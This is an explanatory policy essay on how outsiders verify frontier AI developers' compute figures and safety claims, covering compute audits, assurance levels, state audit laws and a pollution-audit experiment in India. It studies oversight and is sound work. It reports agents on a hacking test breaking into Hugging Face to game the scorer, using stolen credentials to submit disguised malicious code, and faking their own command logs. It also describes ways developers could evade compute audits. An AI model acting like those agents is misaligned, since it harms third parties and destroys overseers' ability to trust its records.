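A cloud company's bill for the example run would show 62.5 million chip-hours. This confirms the number of chips and the time without revealing anything about the model. The bill doesn't show utilisation, so it is consistent with any total from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.35 × 10^26. It also may not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

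A developer could divide its work among several cloud companies so that no single bill looks large. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, expect developers to find creative ways to account for compute. They compare this to splitting bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which US banks must report them. One remedy is a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents a very large amount of compute. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act may not authorise the Commission to impose one, and that cloud companies may resist because they promise clients confidentiality. Such a rule would also be weak against a developer like Google, which owns its data centres and would be reporting on itself.

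Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the example run would use about 87,500 megawatt-hours. A developer that reported a tenth of its true compute would struggle to explain a bill that size. But chips may draw almost as much power at 35 percent utilisation as at 45 percent, and the data centre may also be doing other work, so energy records can't settle a close case.

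The AI Act requires developers to document compute and energy use. Article 53, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission prescribe how to measure them, so that the figures are "comparable and verifiable". A prescribed method could settle much of the argument over utilisation. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that gave energy reporting a low priority for the year.

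Chip inventories are most useful for ruling out companies that had too few chips for a training run. At 40 percent utilisation, a company with 5,000 of these chips would need 520 days for the example run. Training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. An inventory is much less informative about a company with 500,000 chips, which could have finished the run in about five days or never started it. Regulators could use sales records to keep a list of large clusters and their owners. Belfield also proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each change of ownership and sending inspectors on random audits. Without these measures, the count would miss smuggled chips and might list rented ones only under their owner's name.

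Training logs are the most informative evidence. They record how many tokens the model had processed at each step, how its errors fell, and when the run stopped and restarted, so an auditor can use them to redo the architecture-based count directly. They are also the least independent evidence, because the developer writes them and could alter them or hand over the logs of a smaller run. The Commission can demand the logs under the AI Act. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Hungary has proposed going further and stationing EU safety teams inside frontier labs.

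An auditor could test the logs by repeating some of the training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. The auditor would take one checkpoint, train it on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match would be approximate, because small rounding differences build up. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and a tenth of them contain training that the developer didn't report. Re-running 30 segments chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of these, and would take about a day and a half on the original cluster.

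A developer might instead put all the unreported training into a single segment, which 30 random checks would miss 97 percent of the time. The model would change far more in that segment than in its neighbours, so the auditor should also check segments that look unusual. The method has two larger drawbacks: the auditor needs the model's weights and training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and cannot use them to detect a separate training run that the developer never mentioned.

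Monitoring could eventually be built into chips, which would be the closest equivalent to the continuous monitor in a power plant's chimney. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's work stays private. But someone would still have to inspect the chips for tampering. Belfield's plan for an international agreement on chips adds on-chip features only after a registry and random audits. He expects the institutions he describes to take years or decades to build.

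Regulators can also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. Anyone with access to a model can run this check today, but a better training method can also make a model perform this well, so the result is only a reason to investigate. Whistleblowers could reveal undeclared runs, because a run that occupies 50,000 chips for 52 days is hard to hide from the staff who maintain them.

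With these records together, a regulator could probably detect a developer that reported only a tenth of its compute, but probably couldn't distinguish 9 × 10^25 from 1.01 × 10^26. States could make such small differences matter less by requiring a short notice from any developer whose estimate exceeds half the threshold. Both engineers in the earlier example would then have to file one, and the regulator could ask how they chose their utilisation figure. Leading companies also shouldn't stay near the threshold for long, because the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer just under the US threshold this year would be well over it next year.

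### Whether compute still tracks ability

Verifying a model's training compute is of little use if the figure is no longer a good guide to what the model can do. When lawmakers first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was also trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a far smaller version, also beat many frontier models at both, although it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations.

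Good counting rules can solve part of the problem that reinforcement learning poses. Both the EU and California count its compute because it changes the model's parameters. But a single total treats all operations as equal, even though an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pretraining.

Training thresholds don't include the compute a model uses when answering, which makes that compute harder to deal with. The example model, with 500 billion parameters, needs about 10^15 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 10^17. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same. A developer could also run dozens of small models as a team, each well below the threshold.

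Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar gap. Suppose a company trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were generated by the 500-billion-parameter model. Training takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations and generating the text takes another 10^24. The total is a quarter of the EU threshold, although the small model has learned some of its abilities from a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer under the state laws, but another company that distils that model may not be.

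Caputo argued in early 2025 that if pretraining stopped being the main source of progress, more companies would reach the frontier by more varied routes, and regulators could no longer find them by tracking chips. This would undermine a compute threshold much more than an occasional small model would. Erben and colleagues agreed that year that the link between compute and capability had weakened, but they still considered compute the best measure available before release and saw no sign that developers were giving up on larger training runs.

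A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, including many no longer near the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission hadn't committed to doing so, though the internal note from February listed a review among its priorities. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

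More efficient training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead, because a model trained next year with 10^25 operations will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Regulators who want to study the newest models should raise it as the frontier moves, but those who want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering it, and would eventually cover a huge number of developers. A compute threshold works well only for the first purpose. For the second, the EU also allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute.

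### Regulating by capability or by company

The direct alternative to a compute trigger is to cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that, like a duty to disclose test results, this would discourage developers from looking for such abilities. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A capability trigger is also harder to verify than a compute trigger, because an auditor can check a compute figure against an electricity bill but has to repeat a test to check a low score.

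Toner and Fist discuss using benchmark scores, financial cost, energy use or a model's level of integration into society alongside compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, develops the last idea. Reach is a useful measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bias, but a poor one for a model that its developer uses only internally, which may be the company's most dangerous.

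Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their sample statute, the duties apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether synthetic data counts or when a modified model becomes a new one. It could also address dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as a stolen training method or a saboteur on the staff. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so the spending threshold would need fewer updates.

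Company accounts are easier to audit than utilisation rates, but the spending that counts towards a trigger can be hard to define and measure. A large technology company would have to separate frontier AI research from its other work, and could move salaries or chips into a different budget. If a partner supplies computing power in exchange for shares, someone has to estimate what that computing power is worth. A spending trigger would also not cover a company that trains excellent models cheaply. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on a cluster of only 2,048 chips.

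The US state laws already use annual revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue is simpler to verify than research spending because accountants have long audited it. But a revenue test misses a developer that spends $2 billion of investors' money on a powerful model and has nothing to sell yet. California could cover such a company by applying the same duties to any frontier developer above a threshold for either revenue or research spending. California would still need the compute count to establish that the company was a frontier developer.

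## How outsiders check safety claims

An auditor can check a developer's reported training compute against its electricity bill. Safety claims can rarely be checked against outside records like this, so an outsider usually needs access to the developer's model, files or staff. Suppose a developer reports that its new model did badly on a test of bioweapons skills, and that it therefore released the model with ordinary safeguards, as its frontier AI framework allows. An outsider could check this report in several ways.

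| Check | Evidence needed | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the reported test | The same version of the model, the test and its scoring rules | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Check that the developer followed its framework | Records of decisions, and the staff who made them | Whether following the framework prevents harm |
| Judge whether the framework is adequate | Knowledge of the risks, and a standard to judge against | Whether the developer follows it |
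| Investigate an incident | Logs, and the people involved | Whether there were other incidents |

Even re-running a test is hard, because the result can depend on how it is scored. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes about half the time. METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Two honest evaluators could therefore publish figures more than 20 times apart for the same model on the same tasks.

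A score can also be reproducible and wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret string of characters, called a flag, which it was supposed to obtain by hacking a target program. The agents worked out how to compute the flags without hacking the target, but didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had apparently never set up that check. If the agents had submitted the flags, OpenAI would have recorded successes, and an outsider re-running the test with the same scorer could have confirmed them.

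METR's evaluation in June covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95 percent of the agents in the July attack ran on a different, unreleased research model. OpenAI says that on 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation, a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that the agents later misused. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could be entirely correct without revealing the danger from the other model.

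### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor might examine the public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company. The developer might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately might be dangerous together. Or the public product might be well protected while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

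One paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can see and how much it must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still trusts | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months. Sends prompts to several versions of a model, reads its written reasoning and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
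| AAL-2 | Months. Also gets a partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years. Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
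| AAL-4 | Continuous. Also tests the chips for tampering and makes unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ, for example, in how likely an auditor is to find an undisclosed training run. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, the auditor would probably miss it, because the company chooses what to mention and the auditor sees at most a sample. At AAL-3, the auditor would account for the company's use of its chips and should find any major run. At AAL-4, the auditor should find even fairly small runs, because the level's designers assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

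Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They call their cost figures loose estimates. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would get more work if developers followed the advice.

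### What evaluators see in practice

In January 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. A few could test a model before release, usually for a few weeks at most and sometimes for only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Evaluators also had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the developers' own safety teams.

Each evaluator negotiated its own confidential contract with the developer, which could influence when the test took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Some developers didn't name their evaluators, so nobody could ask the evaluators what they had done. Brundage and colleagues also list more mundane problems. Developers changed models mid-test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. They often refused to rule out training on the evaluator's questions, so a later model could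 do well because it had already seen them.

By the summer, the best-placed evaluators had better access. For its June evaluation, METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and could test a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its key safety claims. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, which helps readers judge the results, but they still can't know what METR would have published without needing approval.

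### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see a developer's internal records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That description is fair, but auditors will mostly verify whether a developer followed its own framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Most of the law takes effect a year earlier, but the duty to write and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little record of how developers complied with the Illinois rule. Developers have, however, had to follow frameworks under California's law since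 January 2026.

The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, but it doesn't need a state licence. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. But the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model, so an auditor may have to argue that either is necessary.

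The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact and must justify each redaction. Even if the state requests the report, the Act entitles it only to a redacted version, though the attorney general could presumably demand the rest in a lawsuit.

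The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so a developer could hide an incident and still get a clean audit, unless hiding it also violated the framework. This looks like an oversight, because Illinois will accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own only if that scheme includes audits of incident reporting.

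"Substantially complied" is also undefined. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running 20 evaluations before each release, but runs 19. Whether that is substantial compliance should depend on which one it skipped, since a test for loss of control matters more than a duplicate. The auditor has to make that judgement, and has much less basis for it when the framework is vague.

A clean audit report would show that the developer did roughly what it had promised, which outsiders currently have to infer from what the developer publishes. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting promised risk assessments, for example, an auditor with access to the files could have established whether OpenAI had carried them out. But a clean report can't show that the promises were good enough. The auditor's recommendations only have to cover how the developer could comply better, so an auditor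 that considers the framework dangerously weak has no duty to report that.

Two parts of the audit could go further. The assessment of internal controls must cover whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and a developer can't meet that requirement by writing a vague framework. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor that took this ban seriously would have to check the developer's claims about risk, perhaps by repeating some of its tests. Auditors may prefer to read their duty narrowly, because the extra checks would cost more and could annoy the client. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would make a narrow reading easier to defend.

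### Voluntary certification and protection from lawsuits

California has taken a voluntary approach. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads people or has a serious conflict of interest. Newsom signed a second bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

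No developer has to hire one of these organisations. SB 813 could still help customers and insurers tell competent auditors from incompetent ones, and other states could use its criteria. Illinois, for example, requires audits but has no system for approving auditors.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious than the final law. The original bill had the attorney general designate private certifying bodies for three-year terms (BillTrack50's *CA SB813*). Developers of certified models would have gained a legal presumption that might protect them in civil lawsuits (LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*). By June 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. Under the advanced standards, auditors would have assessed whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and likely uses (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer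 Protection's *SB 813*, 2026). That would have been a way to judge adequacy, but the final law contains neither the commission nor the standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

The original bill resembled a proposal by Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't sue the developer for the damage.

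Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition between certifiers would show which approach works best. He wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. They could also pass safety information between rival companies that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators would compete in a similar way, but every company in the field would have to hire one.

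Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. Suppose certification costs a developer $5 million a year. The developer should join if it expects to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims, but not if it expects to pay only $1 million because courts rarely blame developers for their customers' crimes. However, a developer facing $50 million in claims already has a strong financial reason to prevent misuse, and certification would remove much of that reason. The public gains only if the certifier demands more care than the threat of lawsuits did. Developers would prefer a certifier that demands less, so the scheme depends on how closely the government supervises the certifiers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. The protection he proposes wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, since no customer was misusing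 OpenAI's models.

### Government testers and the EU's scientific panel

Government bodies can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still want private organisations to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with the technology. They also argue that a government would hold too much power if it wrote the rules, enforced them and carried out the audits. In their scheme, the government would approve auditors and punish negligent ones.

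Staff shortages are a reasonable concern about government testers, but private evaluators are short of staff too. Government testers have the advantage of not needing a developer's money, though they do need its cooperation. The British and American institutes have worked with developers by agreement, so a developer that disliked the results could stop taking part.

The EU has more legal power. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then evaluate the model, or appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses access. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

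The panel can raise alerts, but it can't enter a lab or test a model on its own authority. It also needs some reason for suspicion before it raises an alert. If a developer uses a model only internally, that reason would probably have to come from a whistleblower or the developer itself.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders published their closest look yet at a frontier developer's internal records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, without payment.

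OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of data. The first was 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board in the software store, which the agents had used to communicate. Many were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

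Many transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was 3 million, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and nearly a century of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free use of the model, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth, as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

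The investigators were originally supposed to visit only once. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in draft reports that this left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a much broader set. To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is a good check, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

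The investigation changed the public account of the attack. The Decoder had reported in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. A regulator would want to know what the agents were trying to do, because securing the solutions would not have removed their reason for attacking.

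The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their work. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check properly. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

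GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. As a precaution, a different developer's model could read a sample of the same transcripts. If OpenAI didn't want to send confidential files to a competitor, it could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

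The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents had experimented with faking the record of their own commands, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least small traces of this. All the examples the investigators found were obvious tests, though a more skilful fake would have been harder to spot. The investigators also couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

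The agreed scope was seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. It excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether its own investigation was sound or whether its planned fixes would work. The report was not meant to determine whether OpenAI was careful enough, which is largely what California's lawsuit is about.

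OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

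The work doesn't fully match any of the assurance levels. The access to staff and internal records resembled AAL-2, but the investigators had days instead of months, and OpenAI set the limits. By contrast, when the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash in the United States, it can demand evidence by law, decides for itself what to examine and writes its own report. METR has called for AI companies to log incidents systematically, and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. Without a law, companies will still decide which incidents are the most serious.

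### Secrecy, capture and box-ticking

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. Stolen weights or training methods could be worth billions of dollars, and a detailed report on a model's biological skills could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. An auditor could work on the developer's premises, use its computers and publish a redacted report while the board of directors reads the full one. Some software lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but developers and evaluators have tried it only on small systems.

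OpenAI's decision to let three outside investigators read its agents' raw reasoning suggests that confidentiality concerns can be managed. But security rules can also make an audit useless. The investigators could hardly have analysed 1,300 long transcripts under the strictest terms that Illinois allows, which forbid copying and note-taking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. This would at least give the developer a reason to grant access.

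Capture, in which an auditor becomes reluctant to criticise the company it audits, is harder to prevent. The usual remedies address money and jobs, such as disclosing financial ties and making people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. METR took no fee from OpenAI but still felt pressure, because it needs developers to keep giving it access. A legal right of access would relieve much of that pressure, but only if the developer couldn't replace a critical auditor the following year, as Illinois allows it to do.

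Control over publication matters as well. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise leave them generally free to publish. They could dispute the developer's estimate of a risk or complain about how it treated them. This would be a clear improvement on the terms METR accepted in June, which required OpenAI's approval to publish. It would do developers little harm unless they had something embarrassing to hide.

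Audits can also turn into box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that each document exists and nobody asks whether the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests, try to break safeguards and follow up anything suspicious. The work at OpenAI supports this proposal. An auditor following a checklist might have accepted the first 285 transcripts, but the investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen them and got a much better set.

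Auditors are free to investigate, but they have no legal standard for judging what they find. If an auditor finds that a model helps with a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, it can report the figure, compare it with the developer's promises or give its own opinion, but no state law specifies what rate is acceptable.

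## Who pays for verification

From 2028, each large frontier developer covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay its own auditor. The choice probably matters more than the payment, though critics of such arrangements tend to focus on the payment. If a state picked the auditor, fixed the fee in advance and didn't let the developer dismiss the auditor, the developer would have little to offer in return for a favorable report, even though it paid the fee. If taxpayers paid but developers chose, auditors would still compete to please developers.

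Whoever pays for verification may not bear the cost. A developer that pays a $16 million fee can raise its prices, pay its staff less or accept a lower profit. If it is profitable, it can also deduct the fee from its taxable income, which at the US federal rate of 21 percent costs the government about $3.4 million in revenue. A fixed annual fee doesn't depend on sales, so it gives the developer no new reason to change its prices, and shareholders bear most of it, at least at first. A fee that rises with sales works like a small sales tax, and customers usually pay part of it.

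### What verification costs

The obvious expense in verification is staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine model internals, training processes, compute use and governance records, and to interview employees, which requires several kinds of expertise. The developer's own staff also have to write reports, answer questions and find records. Estimates of that cost for frontier AI are scarce, so people borrow figures from elsewhere. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and a co-author, cites research finding that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. For a developer with an annual wage bill of $2 billion, that would be about $27 million a year. But the figure covers regulation of every kind, and a frontier developer may not spend the same share as an average firm.

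The same paper cites California's estimate that businesses would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's consumer privacy law. That law covers vastly more businesses than the frontier AI laws, which apply to only a handful, so the total is a poor guide to what complying with the AI laws would cost.

Tests also use computing power. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits for METR's inquiry into the company's agents, and TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was therefore the funder, the subject and the maker of the main tool. Secure access also costs money because it requires guarded rooms, separate computers and vetted staff.

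Delay can cost more than all of these. O'Keefe and his co-author cite a 2014 US government report on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must prepare for major projects. The average statement took 1,675 days. Preparing one cost between $250,000 and $2 million, which is small next to the cost of a large project standing still for four and a half years. Suppose a new model would bring an AI developer an extra $10 million a day. Holding it back for two weeks would put off $140 million in revenue, 140 times the price of a $1 million audit. A rule that required approval before release could impose this kind of cost, but the annual audit in Illinois avoids it because it doesn't hold up any release.

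The last cost is the harm from false reports that nobody catches. If such a report made a $1 billion disaster 1 percentage point more likely, the expected harm would be $10 million, and it would fall mostly on people who had no part in the audit. Nobody budgets for this harm, so a cheap audit that misses false reports can seem to save money.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had cheap audits of this kind. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

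An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

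- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter got 35,000.

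Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59 percent of the re-checks were over it. The auditors apparently preferred readings that were legal but not suspiciously low. Nearly three-quarters of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks.

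Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. Under the new system, the figure was about 80 percent lower. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the scheme. (When the researchers compared those firms' readings with the re-checks, the difference pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.)

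The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on the worst violations, which left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

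The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

Because all the treated plants got all the changes, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the money. They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. And in each year about 30 percent of the treated plants filed no audit report, so better auditing didn't help with those plants.

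### What would work with five developers

The Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. A state that wanted to assign auditors to frontier developers might have four qualified candidates, and perhaps only one or two without conflicts of interest. That is too few for a useful lottery, but the purpose of random assignment was to take the choice away from the plant, and a state agency could do that by appointing the auditor itself. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated settings it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year. A three-year appointment that the developer couldn't end early would keep most of the benefit.

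Paying verifiers from a central fund should transfer easily to frontier AI. The fund would work as well with five companies as with 500, and it only needs a rule for dividing the cost among them.

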